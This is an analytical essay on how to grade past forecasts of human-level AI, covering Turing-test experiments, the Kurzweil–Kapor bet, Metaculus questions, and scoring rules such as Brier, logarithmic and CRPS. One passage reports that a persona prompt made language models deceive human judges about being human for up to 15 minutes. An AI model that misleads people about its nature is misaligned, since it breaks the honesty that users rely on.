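| Test | Time with each candidate | Judges | To pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, students and Prolific | Up to 5 minutes | 284 participants, taking turns | Judges do no better than chance | GPT-4.5 passed with the persona |
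| Jones and Bergen, longer replication | 15 minutes | 205 participants | Judges do no better than chance | GPT-5 passed with the persona |
| Segersven and Henttonen | About five questions | 36 participants | Judges do no better than chance | ChatGPT 5.2 passed with its own prompt |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2 hours | 3, chosen by a committee | Fool two judges, and rank level with or above two of three people | None yet |

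Each of the three judges in the bet interviews the computer and three people for two hours apiece, so a single trial takes 24 hours. The judges then say whether each candidate is human or a machine and rank all four from least to most human. The computer has to fool at least two judges, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A machine that judges could not tell from a person would sometimes fail, because it could be ranked near the bottom by chance. A session has at least three trials, and Kurzweil did not specify whether the computer must pass all of them.

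The 15-minute result is encouraging for Kurzweil, but it is hard to extrapolate from 15 minutes to two hours. In the longer study, Jones and Bergen found no sign that exchanging more messages made interrogators more accurate, but in the five-minute games, interrogators did better against LLaMa when they talked for longer. The participants also had little reason to prepare, whereas the bet's committee can choose skilled judges.

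The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor is still open. According to the organiser of the prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can settle it. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting platform Metaculus whether a machine would pass this test before 2030. In October 2025, they put the chance at 85%.

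An anonymous commenter on *AGI When?*, another prediction market, thought that Kurzweil would lose under a literal reading of the rules because no company would train an AI to lie so thoroughly about being human. The recent experiments weaken that argument, since a prompt was enough to make general-purpose models deceive people for 15 minutes. Still, a very capable machine could fail a conversation test because it is honest or because it knows too much.

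### Physical work

Nobody has written a comparably detailed test for housework. The closest are two Metaculus questions about general AI, both of which require a single software system to meet every condition. Anthony (2020) asked the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which doesn't require a robot. The harder one does, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces its criteria.

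| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Exams | 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns; a score in the top quarter on SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data | An average of 90% on questions from many academic fields; 90% on interview-level programming problems |
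| Practical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a large model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions |
| Forecast in October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Forecast in mid-2026 | September 2027 (range September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036) |

Neither question had resolved by mid-2026. For weakly general AI, the wording is probably part of the reason. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, was discontinued by its organisers in 2020. AI companies train their models on huge collections of text and would struggle to show that these contain fewer than ten SAT papers. The question can therefore stay open even though AI can discover new mathematics and the question's mathematics requirement is only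 a school exam.

The dates for the two questions were five years and eight months apart in October 2025 and a little over three years apart by mid-2026. This gap may not be only the time robots need to catch up with software, because the questions differ in other ways. For example, the conversation test for general AI is much harder. A separate Metaculus (2022) question asks when an AI will pass a long Turing test with well-informed judges. In October 2025, Metaculus users put that at May 2029, 19 months after their date for weakly general AI. The harder conversation test could therefore have accounted for more than a quarter of the gap at the time, though subtracting one crowd forecast from another gives only a rough estimate.

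Building a model car is a poor test of whether a robot can do housework. The task takes fine finger control, but a robot can do it at a bench with every part supplied, and one successful demonstration is enough to pass. An ordinary home has pets, stairs and saucepans kept in places the robot has to learn. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but counting robots made or sold does not test whether any of them can clean an unfamiliar kitchen.

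### Changing the test afterwards

A grader who knows the outcome can choose whichever test gives the desired result. An admirer, for example, may loosen the test after a near miss. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010, becoming so small that people would wear them in their clothes and have images written directly onto their retinas. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the science journalist John Rennie considered the generous reading that phones and other small devices would take over much of what computers did. He pointed out that by that standard the computer had already disappeared when Kurzweil spoke, since smartphones were on sale.

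Graders can apply Rennie's objection by checking whether the loosened version of a forecast was already true on the day the forecaster made the original. If it was, the loosened version predicted nothing. Kurzweil's defence of some forecasts for 2009 had a similar flaw. He had predicted that people would commonly use translation software to talk by phone across languages, and he later cited as support smartphone apps that had appeared at the end of that year.

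A conversation test can be loosened too. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled about a third of its judges in five-minute chats, and The Daily Dot called it the first computer to pass a Turing test. The pass mark of 30% came from Turing's guess that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that Turing offered this as a prediction about progress, not as the criterion for passing. ELIZA scored 23% with Jones and Bergen's interrogators, which shows that 30% is a low pass mark.

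Kurzweil rejected Goostman and published a transcript to show its weaknesses, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He could have claimed it as a success instead. He later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode that he did not think a 15-minute test was enough. He applied firmer standards here than when he defended the 2009 forecasts, perhaps because he had already agreed to written rules with an opponent.

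A critic can do the reverse and tighten the test after a success. Suppose a machine wins the bet in 2029, and someone who had accepted the bet's rules then objects that real intelligence needs a body. The objection might be right, but it would not make Kurzweil's forecast wrong. Whether the critic has changed the test depends on when they first raised the objection. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued around 1980 that a machine could pass by mimicry alone, as Segersven and Henttonen mention, so people who hold that view today have not necessarily changed the test.

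A conversation test can also get harder without any change to its rules. Interrogators compare each candidate with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and that idea changes as they use chatbots. Jones and Bergen expect results to shift for this reason. A machine that passed in 2025 might fail the same test in 2029, so a grader should record when the test took place and what the interrogators knew about AI.

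### Choosing a fair test

The safest test is one taken from the forecaster's own words. Moravec's 1999 forecast was for "a freely moving machine", so a chatbot cannot fulfil it, however well it talks. Kurzweil's bet is about typed conversation, so a robot's failure to load a dishwasher does not count against it. The two men can therefore get different grades from the same facts, and graders don't first have to decide what human-level intelligence is.

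Forecasters who use a vague phrase often describe what they expect in more detail elsewhere. Moravec wrote about robots that would clean bathrooms and cook from fresh ingredients, which anyone can check. When he used a loose phrase in the same book or article as a concrete example, the example is good evidence of what he meant. Sceptics can fairly object that isolated phrases in old texts are too vague to test. "Humanlike performance" could mean almost anything, and researchers have argued about how to run even Turing's test, which is more specific than most.

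Some forecasts will still be ambiguous. Readers at the time can help clarify them, though they also made mistakes, as Finney did over Moravec's supercomputer date. If two readings remain plausible, the grader should score both and say so. Scoring only the more favorable reading would reward vagueness, since a forecast that allows more readings has more ways to succeed.

A grader should also choose the test before knowing the outcome. It is too late to do that properly for a book from 1988, because everyone now knows about chatbots. But graders can borrow criteria that other people wrote before they could have tailored them to the machines of 2026. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on their rules two decades before ChatGPT, and the first of the Metaculus questions dates from 2020.

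A test set years ago can still be a bad one. On Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the bettors on slow AI progress conceded that they would probably lose. He said his timelines had been too long, but also that he had not thought carefully about the milestones, which AI was on course to reach if existing trends merely continued. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules allow for such problems by letting the two men agree on changes, but only if a rule turns out to be inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intent.

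Reporting the result under several tests makes the grader's choice of test visible. For "human-level machines in the 2020s", the grader would report the hardware figure at a stated precision, the chat results with their lengths and prompts, and the lack of a capable household robot, and note that the decade has three years left. But a long enough list will nearly always include a test that the forecast passes and another that it fails, so admirers and critics can each cite the result they prefer. The grader should name the main test in advance, justify it from the forecaster's text, and report the other results beside it.

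## Partial credit and the arithmetic of scoring dates

A grader who has chosen a test still has to decide how much credit to give a near miss. Weather forecasters argued about this long before anyone tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that the grading of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because nobody could agree on a "scale of goodness". The Brier score is still in use, and statisticians have extended the idea to forecasts of dates.

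Two invented forecasters illustrate the formulas. The early forecaster, writing in the 1990s, expects machines to master conversation in about 2028, with a standard deviation of 8 years. On a bell curve, that means roughly a two-in-three chance of a date between 2020 and 2036. The late forecaster expects it in about 2060, with a standard deviation of 20 years, which gives the same chance of a date between 2040 and 2080. Suppose graders agree that machines passed the chosen language test in 2024.

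### Scoring a yes or no

The simplest question is whether machines would pass by the end of 2026. The early forecaster's curve puts 45% of its probability before that point, and the late forecaster's puts 5%. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The early forecaster scores (0.45 − 1)² = 0.30 and the late forecaster scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, where lower is better. The early forecaster does much better than the late one but slightly worse than someone who said 50%, who would score 0.25.

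The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome)

Here the scores are 0.80 and 3.0, and lower is again better. This rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves a forecaster's score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if wrong. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinitely bad score.

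Both rules are proper, which means that honest probabilities earn the best expected score. A rule that simply scored forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, with higher scores better, would not be proper. Metaculus calculates that under such a rule, if the question were whether a fair die will land on six, an honest answer of 17% would earn 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% would earn 0.80. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits McCarthy with first stating the requirement clearly, in 1956.

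All-or-nothing grading is cruder. The grader reads any probability above 50% as a yes and any below as a no, then marks the answer right or wrong. Forecasters lose nothing by being honest under this rule, but as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, the rule gives the same score to all forecasts on the same side of the threshold. The early and late forecasters would both be marked wrong, although one thought the event nine times as likely as the other did.

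### Scoring a date

Scoring a dated forecast as a yes-or-no question discards most of its information. To use the date itself, a grader can apply the logarithmic score to the probability density the forecaster assigned to the year the event happened. For 2024, the early forecaster's density is about 4.4% per year and the late forecaster's is about 0.4% per year.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the whole curve. For every date, the grader asks whether the event will have happened by then, works out the Brier score for the forecaster's answer, and adds up the results:

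CRPS = sum over all dates of (probability of the event by that date − outcome by that date)²

The outcome is 0 for dates before the event and 1 from then on. The total is in years, which makes it easy to read. For the language test, the early forecaster scores 2.7 years and the late forecaster 25.3.

None of this works on a bare date such as "2028". Taken literally, a bare date puts all the probability on one year, so missing by even one year gives an infinitely bad logarithmic score. The CRPS of a bare date is the error in years, 4 for the early forecaster and 36 for the late one. But scoring the date this way treats the forecaster as certain and assumes that the date was the middle of their range, when it might have been the average or the earliest plausible year.

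Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that a scoring method can rank someone who always predicts the same number above someone who knows how the values arise. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and three forecasters. A statistician knew how the values arose and always predicted the true average, an optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The pessimist had the smallest average error, narrowly beating the statistician, and the optimist won when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast. The statistician lost because the values were skewed, which made their average a poor guide to their median. Gneiting concludes that forecasters need to know the scoring method in advance, or at least which feature of their expectations to report.

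Forecasts of AI are probably lopsided in the same way, since a machine can arrive decades later than predicted but not before the forecast was written. If a forecaster thinks the machine might never arrive, their forecast has no average date.

So a grader has to assume a spread, and the forecasters' own words are little help in choosing one. If Kurzweil's remark that he might be off by "a year or two" meant a standard deviation of two years, an event would have a one-in-30,000 chance of coming eight or more years late. The remark was probably a figure of speech.

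### When the event has not happened yet

Medical researchers often have to score a prediction before they know the outcome. A study ends while some of its patients are still alive, so the researchers know only that those patients lived at least that long. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, handle this by cutting off the forecast at the same point as the evidence. All the probability that a forecaster gave to later dates goes into one category, "not yet". The logarithmic score then becomes

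−ln(probability that the event comes after the cut-off).

Suppose the early and late forecasters each gave the same dates for human-level robots as for conversation. No such robot existed at the end of 2026. The early forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 55% and the late forecaster 95%, so both expected it, but the late forecaster was more confident. An unresolved forecast therefore gets a score that worsens slowly over the years, rather than a pass or a fail. At the end of 2026 the evidence favours the late forecaster by only 1.7 to 1, but if there were still no human-level robots at the end of 2040, it would favour the late forecaster by 16 to 1.

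Grading only the claims that have resolved can be badly misleading. A forecast that something will happen by 2040 can come true on any day before then but cannot fail until 2040 is over, so graders will see the early successes first. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found this problem in tests of AI forecasting systems. At least 3.8% of the questions in one set and at least 10% in another had been included only because the event happened early, which gave away the answer. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of grading.

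The method of Jonkers and colleagues also requires that the cut-off not depend on the event, and graders of old AI forecasts probably break this condition. A hospital study normally ends on a planned date, whatever happens to the patients. But people are grading Moravec and Kurzweil in 2026 largely because language models have become so good. If robots had advanced first, the grading might have started in a different year, with a different result.

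### Claims with several parts

Suppose a forecaster wrote that by the end of 2026, $1,000 would buy 10 trillion operations a second, and machines would hold a conversation, prove new theorems, write computer programs and clean an unfamiliar house. Four of the five parts came true. Under all-or-nothing grading, the claim scores 0 because one part is false. If each part earns a fifth of the credit, it scores 0.8. Some real grading exercises have given half marks to mixed claims, which would give this one 0.5.

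All-or-nothing grading penalizes detail. If each part of a claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, a five-part claim has a 59% chance of passing and a ten-part claim only 35%, so vague forecasters would tend to outscore specific ones. But sometimes the combination is the main claim. If a forecaster argued that cheap computing would bring all four abilities together, the missing house-cleaner is evidence against the argument itself, and deducting a fifth of the credit seems too lenient.

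Grading by parts has the opposite weakness, because forecasters can pad the list. If the same person had added five safe predictions, such as that computers would keep getting cheaper, the score would have risen from 4 out of 5 to 9 out of 10, even though the robot would still be missing. With fifteen safe predictions, it would have been 19 out of 20.

In 1884, the American tornado forecaster John Finley announced that 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would form in a given region had been correct. A critic replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, reanalyzed the figures and found that Finley did have some skill. He had predicted tornadoes on 28 of the 51 occasions when they occurred, whereas the same number of warnings issued at random would have caught about two. The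 thousands of easy "no tornado" forecasts had inflated his percentage and hidden his skill at predicting tornadoes.

Weighting the parts of a claim can change its score considerably. If the house-cleaning robot counts for 60% of the five-part claim and each of the other parts for 10%, the score drops from 0.8 to 0.4. But the grade then depends on the weights, and nothing in the claim determines them. Leaving them out does not avoid the problem, because the scoring rule can still weight questions unequally. Paleka and colleagues describe a list in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but knows nothing about the coin tosses, gets an average Brier score of 0.125. Someone who does only somewhat better than chance on the coin tosses gets a better score, about 0.10, because the Brier score gives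 the coin tosses much more weight.

A deeper difficulty is that the number of mistakes in a false description can depend on the vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains this with an example about the weather. If the day is hot, rainy and windy, "cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake and "cold, dry and still" contains three. But someone could instead describe the weather with "hot" and two invented words, one meaning "hot if and only if rainy" and the other "hot if and only if windy". In that vocabulary, the first description contains three mistakes and the second only one.

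The same trick works on AI forecasts with more ordinary words. Suppose one person predicted both conversing machines and household robots by 2026, and another predicted neither. Only conversing machines arrived, so each person got one out of two right. A grader could instead ask whether conversing machines arrived and whether the two inventions had the same outcome, meaning that both arrived or neither did. The first person then scores one out of two and the second scores zero. If the grader asks about household robots and the same outcome, the scores are reversed, even though all three pairs of questions describe the same predictions.

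One reply is that some categories are more natural than others, so "hot" and "rainy" are better than the invented words. This is plausible for weather but less clear for "human-level intelligence", which people can split into abilities in many sensible ways. The forecaster's own headings are probably the best guide, though the forecaster can pad the list with extra ones.

### Credit for being bold

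Comparing forecasters with each other solves much of the padding problem, because easy claims add almost nothing to a forecaster's score when a rival gets them right too. The comparison uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecast gave to the observed outcome divided by the probability a rival forecast gave it. If one person gave a 99% chance that computers would get cheaper and a rival gave 98%, the ratio is 1.01 when they do. Multiplying the ratios from ten such predictions gives only 1.1.

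Bold claims can score much higher. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance when a rival gives it 5% gains on the rival by a factor of 12 if it happens and falls behind by a factor of about 2.4 if it does not. Metaculus applies the same idea in its Peer score, the average gap between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question. Its Baseline score instead compares the forecast with equal odds on every outcome, a standard Metaculus calls easy to beat.

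How much credit a bold forecast earns depends on the rival it is compared with. The early forecaster's success with language looks impressive next to someone who expected it in 2060, but against someone who expected it in 2035, with a standard deviation of 10 years, the odds in the early forecaster's favor would be only 2 to 1. A fair rival is someone whose view was common among informed people at the time, because any forecast can look good against a bad enough one.

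A bold forecaster can also win by luck. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of questions about American politics in 2025, most of which depend on who wins the 2024 election. A forecaster who treats one result as certain has about an even chance of beating everyone who answered honestly. In a large field, the top scorer has probably made such a bet. Hardware-parity forecasts are also bets on a single factor, the growth of computing power, so success in several related areas may reflect only one good guess.

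### The early and late forecasters compared

The table compares the early and late forecasters on three milestones. The last is a robot that can do simple chores. The early forecaster expected it in 2010, as Moravec did, and the late forecaster expected it in 2040. The standard deviations are still 8 and 20 years.

| Milestone | Position at the end of 2026 | Early forecaster's probability | Late forecaster's probability | Result |
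|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Reached in 2024 | 4.4% per year | 0.4% per year | Favours early, 11 to 1 |
| Human-level robot | Not yet | 55% | 95% | Favours late, 1.7 to 1 |
| Simple household robot | Not yet | 1.7% | 74% | Favours late, 44 to 1 |

The language figure is easy to check. The year 2024 is half a standard deviation before the early forecaster's date and 1.8 standard deviations before the late forecaster's. The early forecaster's curve is also 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 times as tall at its peak, because it is narrower. The ratio is therefore

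2.5 × e^((1.8² − 0.5²) ÷ 2) = 2.5 × 4.46 = 11.1.

Asking only whether machines passed by the end of 2026 gives 45% against 5%, or 9 to 1, so the exact year adds little.

If the grader scores language and human-level robots, the early forecaster wins by 11.1 ÷ 1.7, or about 6 to 1. If the grader replaces the human-level robot with the simple one, the late forecaster wins by 44 ÷ 11.1, or about 4 to 1. In both cases, the world has fluent chatbots and no robot that can do the chores. The winner changes because the early forecaster's 2010 date for the simple robot was 17 years past, more than two standard deviations, while the 2028 date had not yet arrived.

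### How much depends on the assumptions

The standard deviations of 8 and 20 years are assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to them. The next table varies the early forecaster's standard deviation for both language and the simple robot, and keeps the late forecaster's at 20 years.

| Early forecaster's standard deviation | Language favours early by | Simple robot favours late by | Combined result |
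|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 15 to 1 | 2,200 to 1 | Late, 150 to 1 |
| 8 years | 11 to 1 | 44 to 1 | Late, 4 to 1 |
| 12 years | 8 to 1 | 9 to 1 | Late, 1.2 to 1 |
| 16 years | 6 to 1 | 5 to 1 | Early, 1.2 to 1 |

A grader who sympathises with the early forecaster can therefore improve the forecast's score by assuming its author was less sure. Changing the late forecaster's spread matters as much. With a standard deviation of 10 years instead of 20, the late forecaster would have considered success in 2024 extremely unlikely. The language result would then favour the early forecaster by about 720 to 1, and the combined result by 13 to 1.

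The bell curve is an assumption too, and it makes very late dates extremely unlikely. Suppose the early forecaster had kept the 8-year spread but set aside a 10% chance, for each milestone, that it would come after 2050. The score on language would have barely changed. The penalty for the missing robot would have fallen to about 6 to 1, from 44 to 1, and the early forecaster would have come out ahead overall by 1.6 to 1. Nobody can now find out whether a writer in the 1990s privately allowed for that chance.

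Multiplying the ratios is also a problem because AI milestones are unlikely to be independent. Adding logarithmic scores is the same as multiplying probabilities, and as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes, the product is the probability of all the outcomes together only if the events are independent. On a hardware-parity theory, cheap computing brings both language and robots, so if one comes early the other should too. If both forecasts give the two dates a correlation of 0.5, the missing simple robot favours the late forecaster by about 127:1 instead of 44:1. The late forecaster's combined lead grows from 4:1 to 11:1, because success with language in 2024 would have made the early forecaster even more confident that the robot should already be here.

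Near-duplicate milestones cause the biggest distortions. A grader might list cleaning bathrooms, weeding lawns and cooking dinner as separate milestones for 2010. Multiplying the three 44-to-1 ratios gives about 85,000 to 1 against the early forecaster, but all three milestones failed because nobody had built a capable household robot. If one machine would have done all three jobs, the right figure is still 44 to 1. Listing conversation, essay writing and exam questions separately could inflate the early forecaster's lead in the same way, because language models learned them together. Metaculus changes the weights of highly correlated questions in its tournaments, but somebody has to judge how correlated they are.

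Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much evidence there is. With the original spreads, CRPS and the logarithmic score both favour the late forecaster. Counting only the years up to the end of 2026, the early forecaster's total CRPS for language and the simple robot is 14 years and the late forecaster's is 3, where lower is better. If the early forecaster's standard deviation is 16 years, the logarithmic score narrowly favours the early forecaster, but CRPS still favours the late one, with totals of 12 years for the early forecaster and 3 for the late. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the logarithmic score, partly because CRPS favours outcomes near the middle of a forecast regardless of how much probability the forecaster put there.

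CRPS can also mislead a grader who combines finished and unfinished claims. The late forecaster's score of 25.3 years for language comes mostly from years after 2026, when the forecast would still have put the probability that the event had happened below one half. If a grader adds that score to a robot score that stops in 2026, the early forecaster appears to win with a total of 15 years against 26. Jonkers and colleagues avoid this by applying the same cut-off to every forecast, whether or not the event has happened.

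### Who writes the list

A grader could settle on a rule, a spread and a correlation and still reach either verdict by choosing the milestones. Including all three milestones does not help much. If no robot can do simple chores, no human-level robot exists either, so the human-level robot adds nothing once the simple one is on the list. Adding the price of computing would help the early forecaster, and adding the date of each household chore would hurt that forecaster.

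One compromise is to group related claims and give each group equal weight. The groups might be language, robots and computing costs. But a roboticist could reasonably want separate groups for seeing, walking and handling objects, and a linguist could object that translation and conversation are different skills.

When the list was written also matters. Paleka and colleagues found that questions written afterwards from news reports lean towards things that happened, because the press seldom covers things that did not. For the same reason, a list written in 2026 will probably feature language prominently. A list copied from the predictions in *Robot* in 1999 would have been mainly about machines that clean, carry and cook.

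## Whether a wrong route makes a right date luck

Scoring formulas use only probabilities and outcomes, so a sound argument and a silly one earn the same score if they lead to the same date. Patrick Murphy's forecast of frost on 20 January 1838 would earn full marks, although he based it on the moon, which had nothing to do with the frost. Luck may also have helped Moravec, who remarked in 2026 that sometimes one just gets lucky. He predicted that cheap computers as powerful as the brain would arrive in the 2020s, and machines learned to converse and reason in that decade. But they did so with neural networks, which he had dismissed as a fad, and on computers that cost far more than he thought anyone would pay.

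Philosophers call a true belief lucky when the method behind it could easily have produced a false one. In Bertrand Russell's example, a man reads the time from a stopped clock when it happens to be right. If he had looked ten minutes later, the same method would have given him the wrong time. Testing a forecast for luck therefore means finding the assumptions behind its date and asking how far the date would have moved if events had gone slightly differently.

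### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, attacked hardware-parity forecasts in his essay *Biology-Inspired AI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. His main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra had estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, and her median date was about 2050. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had made the same mistake decades earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews the essay and the replies to it.

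Yudkowsky's essay is an invented conversation in which Moravec predicts human-level AI for 2010, reasoning that supercomputers will by then match the brain's roughly 10 trillion operations a second. The real Moravec gave 2010 only as the date for the supercomputer. Correcting the date does not meet Yudkowsky's objection, which is to inferring intelligence from computing power, whatever the predicted year.

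Yudkowsky's argument can be pictured as two lines on a graph. The computing power people can afford rises every year. The computing power they need to build a mind falls every year, because they learn more about how to do it. AI arrives where the lines cross. Moravec had good data on the rising line, but nobody knew where the falling line started or how steep it was. In its place he drew a level line at the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the real crossing should be near that level.

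Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation a brain uses is a poor guide to when AI will arrive. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy in completely different ways, and he expected them to use computation just as differently.

Yudkowsky also accepted that human-level AI might arrive in 2010 anyway, writing that a bad argument for 2010 was no evidence against it. It follows that AI's arrival that year would not have made the argument sound, and on this view a forecaster gets no credit for a right date reached by a wrong account.

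### How much a right date proves

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended both Cotra's report and Moravec. He said he would take a forecast based on electrical power seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power and had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thought computing power came much closer to meeting such conditions. This is a good reply to the 20-watt comparison because it turns a dispute about whether brains resemble computers into a question about the historical record.

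Karnofsky called Moravec's forecast "impressively good" compared with the alternatives, by which he meant most people's feeling that human-level AI was nowhere close. He wrote that if it arrived between 2025 and 2040, the near miss should noticeably raise one's opinion of the reasoning behind the forecast. Karnofsky took Moravec's date to be 2010 to 2020. Moravec actually predicted the hardware for the 2020s and the robot for 2040, which would make the case stronger.

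A right date is modest evidence that the method behind it was sound. Suppose a sound method has a 50% chance of landing within ten years of the true date, and guesswork has a 20% chance. Someone who had given Moravec's method a 20% chance of being sound should raise that to 38% after a hit, which still leaves the method more likely unsound than sound.

Guesswork may also have had better odds than that. Yudkowsky cited a half-serious law from Charles Platt, who interviewed Moravec for Wired, that forecasters always put AI thirty years away. If they choose dates because a few decades sounds reasonable, whoever is writing a few decades before AI arrives will look wise. Astral Codex Ten notes that Matthew Barnett tested the law on a collection of past forecasts. After he removed dates later than 2100, the median forecast was 25 years ahead, but that cutoff was arbitrary, and without it the trend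 fitted the law poorly. Moravec's repeated "forty years" looks like the same habit, though he later settled on 2040.

### Whether computing power set the pace

Moravec based his date on the claim that affordable computing sets the pace of AI progress. Carl Shulman, a researcher who replied to Yudkowsky's essay, defended the claim by noting that the computing power used for AI had grown by many factors of ten, while the number of people working on it had grown by only a few factors of ten. He also argued that much software progress happens because researchers get faster machines to experiment on.

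Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, asked whether a chatbot like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, if it had a big enough computer. It plainly could not. Mark Xu answered that every algorithm has a range within which more computing power improves it, and beyond that range the gains stop. Better algorithms matter largely because they extend the range. On this account, computing power determines how fast AI improves, but only if people keep finding programs that can use it.

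Paul Christiano's figures from chess show that the share of progress due to hardware depends on the standard chosen. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware and the old algorithms, it could have won on less than a thousandth, so hardware looks far more important by that standard. Software looks more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could not use enough extra computing power to get there. Moravec's claim about what drove progress is therefore true only in a weak form.

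Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives Moravec more credit. It argues that simple neural networks become steadily more intelligent as their size, data and computing power grow. Gwern had doubted this when he became interested in AI in 2004, because it sounded like "if you build it they will come". GPT-3 changed his mind, and he wrote that people had built the computers and the algorithms had come.

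This describes the assumption behind Moravec's date better than Moravec did. His date required somebody to find a suitable program, though not any particular one, soon after the computing power became cheap. Cotra made a similar assumption explicit. She estimated the cost of one route to AI in detail, on the theory that by the time it was affordable, somebody would have taken either that route or a cheaper one.

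Gwern goes too far in listing Moravec among the "diehard connectionists", the people who believed in neural networks when hardly anyone else did. Moravec deserves credit for expecting learning programs to work well on fast computers, but the connectionists picked the right program. Gwern also concedes that, as far as he knows, nobody made a numerical prediction that GPT-3's new abilities would appear at the scale where they did.

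### The brain estimate and the $1,000 computer

Language models seem to support Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, which only had to be roughly right, but the agreement is too loose to confirm it. The figures in *Hurtling through 2026* imply that a leading model producing 50 tokens a second needs a fifth of the computing power he estimated for the brain. But that speed is arbitrary, and at a person's speaking pace of three or four tokens a second, the model would need less than a fiftieth. It also would not be seeing or walking at the same time, as a person can.

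The price curve was also right partly by luck. Moravec put the computing power available to individual AI programs in 1998 at about 500 MIPS. In 2010 Nvidia released the GTX 580, a $500 graphics card that did about 1.6 trillion operations a second. Two of them cost $1,000 and were more than 6,000 times as fast as the 1998 machines, which works out at a doubling every year, as Moravec had assumed. Progress then slowed to four doublings in 14 years. The RTX 5090 of 2025 does about 105 trillion operations a second for $1,999, or 52 trillion per $1,000, which is almost no improvement per dollar on the RTX 4090 of 2022. Graphics cards gave the curve a large boost early on, partly because their makers quote top speeds, and that boost roughly made up for the later slowdown.

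Moravec based two predictions on the $1,000 threshold. He thought that AI research would speed up once individual researchers could afford powerful machines, and Gwern shows that this happened close to when Moravec expected. In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the boom in neural networks, on two GTX 580s in a computer that cost about $1,500. Moravec also used the threshold to predict when humanlike machines would make economic sense. That prediction failed because AI companies share the cost of their computers among many users.

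### Running a mind and training one

Moravec calculated the price of a computer that could run a mind. Modern AI also needs a far larger computation beforehand to train the model. GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, suggested questions for *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, including whether training or running a model is the better analogy to animal intelligence. A question on the main list is what Moravec underweighted most in his forecasts, and the options include "economic willingness to spend".

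In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the characters from Open Philanthropy accuse Moravec of missing an obvious gap. Yudkowsky defends him by arguing that long, separate training became standard only after neural networks took over the field. Neither side accounts for the factory computers in Moravec's 1998 paper, which would do the training with perhaps a thousand times the power of a robot's own computer. At his price of $1,000 for a brain's worth of computing, a factory computer would cost about $1 million. One can calculate how long such a machine would take to train some real models.

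| Model | Operations in training | On Moravec's $1,000 computer | On his factory computer | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 100 years | 5 weeks | About $5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 years | 1 year | $5.6 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 years | 160 years | About $490 million |

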